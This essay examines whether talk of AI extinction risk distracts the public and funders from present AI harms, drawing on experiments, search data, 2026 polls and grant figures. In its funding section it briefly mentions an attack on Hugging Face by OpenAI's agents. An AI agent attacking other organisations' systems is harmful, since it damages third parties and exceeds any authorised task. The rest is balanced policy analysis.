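Researchers have tested the distraction argument in experiments where members of the public read news about AI and then judged several of its risks. Those who read about extinction became more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but they did not consistently take present harms less seriously.

This is good evidence about what people believe just after reading the news, but weaker evidence about attention, which critics say is the scarce resource. Someone can still believe that biased software is a serious problem without ever reading another article about it.

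### The headline experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments from February to June 2024. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines about AI in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would read different content in the same style. Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines on one theme: existential risk, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines.

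Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice. Participants rated existential risks, present harms and benefits on up to three scales:

- **Capability:** how likely AI is to cause a problem, or to be capable of causing it (1 to 5 in Study 1, and both 1 to 5 and 1 to 10 in Study 3).
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years (1 to 10, in Studies 2 and 3).
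- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened (1 to 10, in Studies 2 and 3).

Hoes and Gilardi added likelihood and impact after Study 1 because they realised that the capability question might be mixing the two together.

They also registered 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. Even if the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would probably come out "significant" by chance at the usual 5% threshold. They therefore adjusted their p-values, which measure how likely chance alone would be to produce an effect at least as large as the one observed. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

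| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
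| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised the capability rating for present harms as well as for existential risks, whereas distraction would have lowered the rating for present harms. The rise in Study 3 was smaller, and chance could explain it.

One result in Study 2 supports the critics, some of whom fear that bias will look trivial next to the end of the world. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the conventional cut-off of 0.05, but that is a poor reason to ignore the result. These readers also rated present harms as somewhat more likely, though chance could easily explain that difference.

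A better reason for doubt is that Study 3 measured views on impact again, with more people, and found a small rise indistinguishable from zero. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, but not a fall of 0.42.

However, the studies differed in two ways, either of which might matter. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated all the statements. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, less than 2% of the scale's range.

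People in Study 3 rated present harms well above existential risks for both capability and likelihood, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, perhaps because they used the top of the scale for anything very bad. A ten-point scale can't show that one very bad thing is a million times worse than another, so the similar ratings don't necessarily mean that people think a catastrophe for humanity is about as significant as biased decisions or lost jobs.

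### What can one set of headlines show?

The experiments are a fair test of whether reading about extinction makes people less concerned about present harms. They do not test what happens when coverage of extinction replaces other coverage. If an editor has room for ten stories about AI each week and increases the number about extinction from one to four, the editor must drop three others. Readers may then not learn about a faulty benefits system or a new kind of scam, even if the extinction stories do not make them less concerned about such harms.

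Participants could also give every risk a ten, whereas a funder can't give the same money to two groups. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and asked people to rank outcomes. But their published test of distraction uses capability, likelihood and impact, which don't measure how much time or effort someone would give to a problem.

The participants answered after one short exposure, so the studies can't show whether hundreds of such stories over several years would have a larger effect or whether people would get used to them. By 2024 many participants had probably seen the 2023 warnings. If those warnings changed their views of present harms, they did so in the control group too, so the comparison would miss the change.

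Editors, funders and legislators could behave differently from the public. Editors watch what rival papers print and what readers click on, a foundation's board may change its priorities after talking to one persuasive scientist, and legislators hear from lobbyists and expert witnesses. But public opinion still influences them, and in these experiments voters did not stop caring about bias or jobs. That makes it less likely that politicians will neglect present harms because voters have lost interest, though existential risk could still distract politicians, editors or funders in other ways.

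### Does worry run out?

Climate researchers have studied for two decades whether concern about one danger reduces concern about others. The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the phrase "finite pool of worry" for the idea that it does, because people have a limited capacity for worry.

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a test of whether attention to one threat reduces attention to another. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh studied Twitter, and found that people posted less about climate change when there were more COVID cases and deaths.

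These findings are compatible if people have a finite pool of attention but not of worry, as a 2023 study by Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues suggests. Attention to climate change tended to fall as attention to the pandemic rose, but people who became more worried about the pandemic tended to become more worried about other threats too.

If the same is true of AI, the results of the headline experiments and the critics' claim could both be correct. Extinction stories might lead people to read and talk less about biased software even if their concern about it stays the same or grows.

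A weakness of the analogy is that the pandemic was an immediate danger that took attention from a slower one, while Richards and colleagues claim that with AI, a speculative danger takes attention from present ones. Full hospitals may attract much more attention than a prediction about superintelligence.

Environmental policy provides a closer parallel. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and some people who work on immediate environmental damage complain that climate change draws attention away from it. But rich countries mostly got air pollution under control before they began to worry about climate change, and poor countries continued to treat air pollution as a problem. The share of deaths due to air pollution has fallen over the past three decades. It might have fallen faster without the climate debate, so the parallel is only weak evidence about whether attention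 to long-term risks reduces attention to present harms.

### What happened after the warnings of 2023?

In spring 2023, the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI. These events let researchers look outside experiments for signs that existential risk was distracting people from present harms. Later that year, an AI governance analyst closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp collected evidence on whether present harms had lost attention.

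Most of the evidence came from Google searches since January 2022. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and searches about existential risk might rise together only because a new chatbot has made people curious about AI. The analyst therefore assumed that general interest in AI affects both, and estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in present harms when general interest was held constant.

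The estimates below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much interest in each topic normally varies. An increase of 0.3 would raise a topic from average interest to about the 62nd percentile. The last column compares interest after the warnings with interest between the launch of ChatGPT and the warnings.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (95% range) | Change in searches after the warnings |
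|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to +0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (+0.20 to +0.59) | −0.1 |

The model covered 14 topics, people and organisations associated with present harms. Ten estimates were indistinguishable from zero, two were clearly positive and two clearly negative. The analyst concluded that concern about existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present harms so far.

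The two negative results deserve more weight than they get in that conclusion. Only four of the 14 searches were for topics, and the rest were for critics of the AI industry and organisations in the field. Both negative results were for topics, copyright and AI ethics, while the positive ones were for a critic and a campaign group. A public quarrel about extinction may have made some of the critics better known without making people more curious about the harms they study, but four topics are too few to establish this.

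Searches for copyright rose a lot after the warnings. The negative estimate means that, if the model is right, they would have risen even more without the interest in extinction. But most people who search for "copyright" are probably not thinking about AI, so copyright is one of the least informative topics in the set.

The larger problem is confounding, which the analyst acknowledged. The model works only if nothing else drives searches for both existential risk and the other topic. If one witness at a televised hearing discussed extinction and another discussed biased software, both kinds of search would increase, and the model would wrongly show that interest in extinction had caused the interest in bias. A big copyright lawsuit in a week with no extinction news would produce an error in the other direction.

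As a check, the analyst ran the model on five well-known advocates of AI safety, who should benefit from interest in existential risk. The model's estimates showed gains of 0.1 to 0.3 for four of them and a loss of 0.1 for the fifth. Bender, a leading critic of the extinction warnings, had a larger estimated gain than any of them. Perhaps journalists sought a critic's response whenever they covered the warnings, or perhaps the estimates reflected something else.

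The other evidence from 2023 points in the same direction as the search data but is no stronger:

- **Followers:** Prominent critics did not gain Twitter followers any more slowly during the extinction coverage. At least three of them (Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan) gained followers in a sudden jump around that time or soon after.
- **Grants:** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant had been $0.57 million over five years, so the yearly amount roughly quadrupled. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, with no timetable.
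- **Policy:** President Biden's executive order on AI, announced in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British summit on AI safety that followed gave three of its four roundtables on risk to subjects related to existential risk.

The summit is some evidence of displacement, although its organisers said other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. The grants are weak evidence against displacement because foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have started considering some of these before the warnings. All the evidence covers less than a year, which is too short to show a gradual change in what officials and foundations consider important.

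### Which messages persuade people to act?

Some people who fear a catastrophe have concluded that talking about extinction is a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

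In each of 15 questions, people saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Unlike the headline experiments, this method prevents people from rating every message highly.

Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, whose results varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of the six among people aged 18 to 24.

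The test compares messages with each other, so it can't show whether extinction talk reduces concern about jobs. If one message wins a question, the other three lose it, whatever people think of them. The result still gives some reason to doubt the distraction argument, because extinction is unlikely to monopolise public concern if people find it less compelling than jobs or children when the themes appear side by side.

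The ranking also doesn't divide neatly into near-term and long-term risks. Weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, ranked above both inequality and mental health. The average for mental health was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made somebody doubt what was real. Without it, people would have picked the theme as best and as worst about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score for extinction with three ideas from psychology. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms affect opinions about AI.

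In Google search data up to September 2025, searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the 2023 statement but stayed low overall. The biggest surge was in searches for "AI suicide" in August 2025, after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation" and "AI extinction" rose at the same time. In this case, a present harm seems to have drawn attention to the wider subject rather than away from it.

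Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk. They suggest campaigning on jobs and children to win measures such as independent audits and testing before release, which could later help prevent a catastrophe. Under this plan, people worried about extinction would themselves work to draw attention to present harms. Trippenbach and Scala concede that the plan could fail if legislators stop at something narrow, such as age limits for chatbots.

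Agreeing with a message in a survey is also very different from acting on it. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

### Did worry about present harms fall in autumn 2026?

Extinction risk from AI received far more coverage in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. If worrying about extinction made the public worry less about present harms, concern about jobs, children or bias should have dropped as the coverage spread.

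Polls show that the two kinds of concern coexist. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 American adults conducted from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver from rural Minnesota, interviewed for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), was still most worried about a line of self-driving trucks taking his job.

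Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which is a reasonable, if vague, measure of concern about ordinary harms. That share had changed little since March and had not fallen.

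Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, and 52% picked people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% picked AI agents acting on their own. The larger group wasn't necessarily thinking of present harms, because its answer would also cover a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

Other polls suggest that unease about AI in general is growing. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a change that sampling error might explain. Chapman University's yearly survey of fears found in October that Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Evidently,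 people still worried about AI's effects on politics and the economy after a month of headlines about extinction.

Worry about jobs had been rising beforehand. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Gallup published that figure on 15 September, so the interviews may have ended before most of the extinction coverage. A June Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 53% of Americans worried that AI could put jobs in their own household at risk (*Reuters/Ipsos poll finds growing anxiety over AI adoption*, Europe Sun). Repeating that question would be an obvious way to measure any change.

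Differences between political groups offer another rough check. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. If fear of extinction pushed out other worries, we might expect liberals to have become less concerned about jobs. But in the poll Labow describes, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to want the government to protect workers. This is only suggestive, since "liberal" and "Democrat" are different categories and Democrats may already have cared more about workers.

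None of these figures compares worry about jobs, children or bias just before and just after the September coverage. Polls from different firms can't supply that comparison, because small changes in wording make a large difference to the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds that many people take a neutral answer when the pollster offers one, as 37% did in a recent Pew survey. Our World in Data, where Roser works, also notes that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods are rare.

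The polls are also weak evidence about attention, because someone who tells a pollster that both human control and workers' jobs are "very important" has not had to choose between two articles or two candidates. Counts of news stories, searches and questions in legislatures would better show whether attention to one subject reduces attention to the other.

Bias is the hardest case to judge. The autumn figures cover jobs and the economy, where almost everybody can imagine being harmed, but not discrimination by software. In the 2025 message test, the theme closest to bias was inequality, which did poorly even against jobs and children. Bias could therefore lose public attention while concern about AI's other present harms holds steady, and it might lose that attention to unemployment as much as to extinction.

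## Where does the money go, and has one stream shrunk the other?

In 2015 a single grants competition paid for research on superintelligence, jobs and autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute ran it a few months after its open letter on robust and beneficial AI, mostly with money from Elon Musk. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, reported awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. One team planned to work on keeping a superintelligent system's goals in line with human values. Others wanted to make AI systems explain their decisions, keep the economic effects of AI beneficial, or keep AI-driven weapons under human control. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained at the time that *Terminator* stories drew attention from "the real issues posed by future AI".

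One of the grants went to Owen Cotton-Barratt to model how safety researchers should divide their effort between near-term and long-term problems. The proposal gave a reason for favouring each. People are short-sighted and better at answering questions close at hand, so they may neglect long-term problems. But near-term problems can only be worked on now, while more researchers will be available to work on long-term ones later.

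Musk had capped the money for this round at $6 million. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because it thought that several good proposals would miss out. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the competition would very probably have rejected the extra projects without this money, though some might have found another funder. Open Philanthropy liked the mixture of topics because the field was too young for anyone to know which research would matter.

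A new donor increased the total funding, so work on superintelligence could get more money without taking any from the projects on jobs and weapons. Since then, the largest funders have mostly written separate rules for the two kinds of work.

### Rules that keep the two apart

Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered six areas, including law, company policy and international agreements, but excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI".

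This rule sorts projects by the size of the harm they might prevent, not by when that harm would occur. The call's list of possible projects includes a database of AI incidents, and its section on law mentions liability and antitrust. Such work could also help people harmed by current systems, but a project aimed only at stopping biased hiring software would not have qualified.

Project Tailwind, which Coefficient launched in September 2026 to help people start AI safety organisations, has a stricter rule. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the funder automatically filters out proposals "not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI", partly to keep the number of applications manageable. Eligible founders can request from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The rule could exclude projects aimed at the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes. For example, protecting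 courts and newspapers from easily produced falsehoods might reduce the chance of a catastrophe decades from now, but only indirectly.

Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Mozilla, mostly funds work on how AI affects people's lives now. MacArthur announced the coalition in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. The money is for democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. "Security" could include catastrophic risk, but the announcement's examples are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit.

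The coalition named the first recipients of grants from its shared fund in May 2026. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists grants of $500,000 each to groups such as the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on labour and government, and the DAIR Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded. Another $3 million will pay for meetings in libraries across the country about how communities can influence AI.

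Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) also has exclusions. It covers only education, labour and culture, three of the coalition's five areas, and does not accept projects that only do research. It offers between $75,000 and $1 million for projects led by the people affected, such as workers challenging surveillance by their employer. A university team that wanted only to measure bias in hiring software would therefore be ineligible for this call as well as for Coefficient's.

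The two sets of rules can overlap, because Coefficient selects by the size of the harm and Humanity AI by the part of society affected. A workers' organisation preparing for AI that could do almost every job might satisfy both. The rules can also conflict, because Humanity AI prioritises projects that use open models, which anyone can download and modify, while some people who fear catastrophic misuse want to restrict such models.

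### Funders that support both

The Survival and Flourishing Fund spends most of its money on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. Its original donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute. In 2024 the fund added separate panels of judges for projects that promote freedom and projects that promote fairness.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) calls a society fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances", which would cover a lot of work on biased software. The fund created its fairness and freedom panels because it thought judges looking for consensus would pass over values associated with the political left or right. It also calls fairness and freedom a stepping stone to reducing future risks, so it doesn't see them as a rival cause.

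At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, every eligible application goes to all the judging panels. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists Atoosa Kasirzadeh as a fairness judge and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as a main judge. Both had argued in print that present harms and catastrophic risks are connected.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $10 million to $20 million for the main panel's choices and less for each of the other panels'. But Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the grant platform's digest of funders, updated on 1 November, reports that the freedom panel's choices received the most, $31.2 million against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. The main panel's choices received $13.5 million and the fairness panel's $8.0 million. Another $10.4 million did not come from any one panel.

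Fairness therefore got $8.0 million, about 13% of the $63.1 million total. The fund's other estimates imply that it had planned $2 million to $4 million for fairness, so the actual amount was about twice the top of that range. Some of this money may not have gone to present harms. The fairness label means only that the fairness panel chose the project, and the judges could have picked one that prevents a catastrophe because they thought it would also make society fairer.

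The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, addresses both kinds of risk in a single programme. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba heads the programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI* lists four priorities: engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, human control of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. He describes all four as involving "large, near-term risks", although many people would call the first and third long-term. The early OpenAI team thought that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment. Zaremba now considers alignment only one part of what is needed.

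The OpenAI Foundation also gives money to local charities. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 of them in October, including arts groups, newsrooms and organisations that help people with housing or disability benefits. An earlier round was the same size, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These grants mostly help charities explore what AI can do for them, so not all of them count as spending on present harms. The foundation also has a financial interest in the subject, since much of its wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

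Coefficient has a mixed programme of its own, outside its AI safety budget. In 2026 it offered $10 million to $30 million for work on global health and wellbeing in an era of transformative AI. ASU's *Funding Opportunity*, a notice for researchers at Arizona State University, explains that the call was for projects such as helping poorer countries adapt to job losses or getting new medicines to the people who need them, not for new AI health tools. Coefficient's safety grants concern the same technology, but the harms here are unemployment and unequal access to medicine, which people usually call near-term. Even the full $30 million would be about 3% of what Coefficient expected to spend on AI safety that year.

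### How much money is there?

Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety has grown about sixfold in two years, according to figures in its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The table compares Coefficient with other funders, and most of the figures for the smaller ones come from Manifund.

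| Funder | Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and building up the field | $168 million (2024), $351 million (2025), over $1 billion (2026) | 2024 and 2025 committed; 2026 expected |
| Coefficient Giving | Biosecurity | $30 million (2024), $65 million (2025), over $150 million (2026, by September) | Grants made |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | $60 million (2025) | Directed, mostly on behalf of other donors |
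| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Mostly extinction risk from AI | $35 million (2025), $64 million (2026) | 2026 figure recommended, may change |
| Macroscopic | AI misuse, AI welfare and other causes | $30 million (2025), up to $100 million (2026) | 2026 planned |
| Astralis Foundation | AI safety, mainly in Asia and Europe | About $100 million (2026) | Planned; over $60 million raised by August |
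| Lightcone Commons | AI safety | About $45 million (first round, 2026) | Expected; no results published by 1 November |
| Schmidt Sciences | AI safety research | $10 million (2025) | Given |
| OpenAI Foundation | AI resilience | Over $130 million (2026) | Not final in June; no list of grants by 1 November |
| OpenAI Foundation | Community charities | $50 million (2025–26), $50 million (2026) | Awarded |
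| Humanity AI, all members | Democracy, education, culture, labour, security | $500 million over five years | Pledged in October 2025 |
| Humanity AI, shared fund | The same | $8 million (May 2026) | Awarded |
| Humanity AI, open call | Education, labour, culture | $10 million | Applications opened in September 2026 |
| Alignment Project (Britain) | Alignment research | Over £27 million | Pooled from government, companies and charities |
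| AI Forge (United States) | Interpretability, control and robustness | About $1.5 million per award | Second round opened in 2026 |

Humanity AI's $500 million pledge comes to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026. It has visibly awarded far less. The Mellon Foundation announced "more than $18 million" in May, but $10 million of that was for the open call, and Humanity AI (2026) did not invite applications until 10 September. That leaves about $8 million, which excludes grants the ten foundations make from their own budgets. Those grants also count towards the pledge, so the shared fund alone understates the coalition's spending.

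Pledges sometimes go unpaid. Manifund notes that the Navigation Fund, an American foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety but seems never to have provided it. The OpenAI Foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year across all its programmes. By late September it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million.

Adding up the table would count some money twice. Moskovitz is the main source of Coefficient's funds, and also gave $29.0 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes hundreds of small grants itself. The table omits the biggest pledge from a company, Nvidia's $250 million over five years for British research on the safety of AI agents, because it is in computing power, not cash.

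Even Coefficient's own figures differ. Its public database shows $409 million in 2025 for the two funds that Manifund counts as AI safety, while its post gives $351 million for a different set of programmes. The database also omits some of the largest recent grants, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. As a result, the main AI fund appears to have spent $240.6 million in 2026 by autumn, down from $324.3 million in 2025, although Coefficient said its AI safety commitments were on course to nearly triple in 2026. This decline did not happen, and it would mislead anyone using the database to look for displacement.

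The purposes in the table are also approximate. Some of the money for catastrophic risk pays for work on present failures. Coefficient is giving more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is also giving $68 million to Epoch AI, a research group that is adding programmes on the economics of AI.

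The table probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of funding, because Manifund compiled its digest for people interested in AI safety. The digest does not cover foundations that fund civil rights groups, universities that pay for their own research on bias, or regulators that investigate fraud. But the gap between the two largest philanthropic efforts is real, and it is growing. If Humanity AI spends its pledge evenly across years, Coefficient's funding was about three and a half times Humanity AI's in 2025 and about ten times in 2026.

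### Did AI safety take money from global health?

A gap of that size is not evidence that money moved from one side to the other. Displacement is easier to test for in a funder that supports both AI safety and another cause from the same fortune, as Coefficient does with global health. Malaria and malnutrition are not harms from AI, but they are urgent and well documented. If fear of a future catastrophe pulled money away from present suffering, health programmes would be a likely place to see it.

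In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for 2026 to programmes recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for the health programmes that do the most good per dollar. In July, Coefficient's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a further $825 million. That increase is nearly twice what GiveWell committed from all its donors in 2025, which GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) puts at $418 million. Recent grants in this programme include $6.1 million to vaccinate children in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and $10.2 million to add iron to flour in India, at about $0.17 per person a year.

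Health and AI safety therefore both gained in 2026. The figures for 2025 suggest that other causes, as a group, also gained that year. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in total, more than 50% above the year before, which implies a rise of at least $333 million. Commitments to AI safety rose by $183 million, from $168 million to $351 million, and those to biosecurity rose by $35 million. That leaves at least $115 million of growth for all other causes, if Coefficient counted these sums in the same way.

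Most of this was possible because Good Ventures had more to spend. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported in December that Good Ventures' available assets had grown by roughly half since the end of 2023. Coefficient also expects large new donations to global health from others, so it would rather fund the best projects now than save money for a time when many donors will be competing to fund them. The United States also cut foreign aid sharply in 2025, which left more good projects without money, though Coefficient doesn't give this as a reason.

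Expectations about AI played a smaller part, and they increased health spending in 2026. Coefficient and Good Ventures think that transformative AI, if people handle it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less health aid. Money for health would then do more good now than later, which is a reason to spend a fixed amount sooner but not to increase the total. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) calls the increase "a one-off surge" and warns that the future donations it expects may never arrive, because they depend on the value of some "extremely volatile assets". Coefficient does not name these assets, but shares in AI companies are an obvious candidate. If their value collapsed, health spending in 2027 could be much lower.

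A funder's minimum standard for grants is another sign of whether a budget is under pressure. Coefficient Giving roughly halved its standard for health and wellbeing in 2026, so a health project now needs to save a year of healthy life for about $100 rather than about $50. If AI spending had been shrinking the health budget that year, the standard should have become stricter. But the new standard is the same as in 2022–23, so Coefficient had tightened it in between. Competition from AI safety could have contributed to the tightening, as could a fall in Good Ventures' assets or a better supply of health projects, and the 2026 change doesn't help distinguish between them.

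Some of the same dollars now serve both causes. Coefficient sometimes invests in companies that work on AI safety or biosecurity. According to Manifund, Coefficient and Good Ventures normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that they have no financial interest in the AI policies they support. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The charity may get much more or less than that, depending on what the shares turn out to be worth.

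None of this tells us much about biased software or online fraud. Coefficient's rules exclude most work on such problems from its AI programmes, so there were no such grants to cut when its AI safety budget grew. Scott Alexander had made much the same argument about other donors. A critic can fairly object to the exclusion, but that objection is to the funder's original priorities and would be just as valid if its spending had never grown.

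Clear cases of a funder switching from one kind of risk to the other are hard to find. The Long-Term Future Fund, which Alexander used as his example, closed in August 2026 and was replaced by a new Transformative AI Fund. That change moved the emphasis from long-term risks in general to AI, and took no money from work on present harms. The Future of Life Institute shifted slightly toward near-term risks. Its programme for people who make videos and other media about AI now gives priority to the "race to replace" workers and to growing harms from advanced systems, as well as to loss of control. The grant records described here show no funder closing a programme on bias, fraud or jobs to pay for work on catastrophe.

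### Does giving to one cause reduce giving to others?

Economists have studied this question using natural disasters, which lead people to donate for reasons unrelated to other charities' appeals. Tatyana Deryugina and Benjamin Marx used American tax records to study giving after deadly tornadoes. In areas more than 20 miles from a tornado's path, households gave over $1 million more per death. Charities in those areas did not lose donations as a result, and the estimates were precise enough to show that at most 16 cents of each extra dollar came from other causes.

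Kimberley Scharf, Sarah Smith and Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm found that British disaster appeals changed when people gave to other charities, but did not reduce the total. David Reinstein's findings on large donors are less reassuring. He followed American households over several years and found signs that when those who gave large amounts gave more to one type of cause, they tended to give less to others.

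If donors to AI safety behaved like the households in the tornado study, an extra $100 million for catastrophic risk would take at most $16 million from all other causes combined. Work on the present harms of AI would lose only a small part of that. But a household can pay for its donation by eating out less often, whereas a foundation that has already set its budget for the year has to replace one programme with another unless its trustees agree to spend more.

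Large foundations can also draw on money they intended for later years, as Good Ventures is doing now. Displacement might then take a decade to appear and affect causes nobody has thought of yet. A study that follows donors for a few months after a disaster would not detect this effect.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, says that staff time is the main limit on its AI and biosecurity work, so money may not be the constraint at the moment. It has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs only one other person's approval. When a funder has more money than it can responsibly give away, another AI grant does not have to reduce anyone else's budget, though it may still take up the time of a grant-maker who could have assessed something else. AI grants would again take more money from other work if the funder's assets fell or it hired enough people to spend them.

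### The American research cuts of 2025

Research on some present harms did lose money in 2025, but for another reason. In April the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the computer science research at American universities, began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, including those for work on diversity, equity and inclusion, and on misinformation. It cancelled hundreds, many of them unrelated to AI. Courts later ordered the agency to restore some of them.

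President Trump's administration had campaigned against diversity programmes, and it regarded much misinformation research as support for censorship. Those objections would have applied even if nobody had worried about superintelligence. They also affected research on bias in schools and medicine, which does not compete with AI safety for grants.

The cuts make before-and-after totals especially misleading. Spending on catastrophic risk rose as research on bias and misinformation lost funding, which would look like displacement even if the government would have made the same cuts without that rise. Any count of American grants or papers that runs through 2025 has this problem.

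A critic could reply that years of talk about extinction made the cuts easier by making bias seem less important. The National Science Foundation has also since joined the defence research agency DARPA in running AI Forge, which pays universities to study interpretability, control and robustness. Someone whose grant on biased software has just ended may see that as a replacement. It would be evidence of displacement if officials had cancelled the old grants to fund the new ones, or had defended the cuts by pointing to more serious dangers from AI. The reasons they gave publicly were about diversity and censorship.

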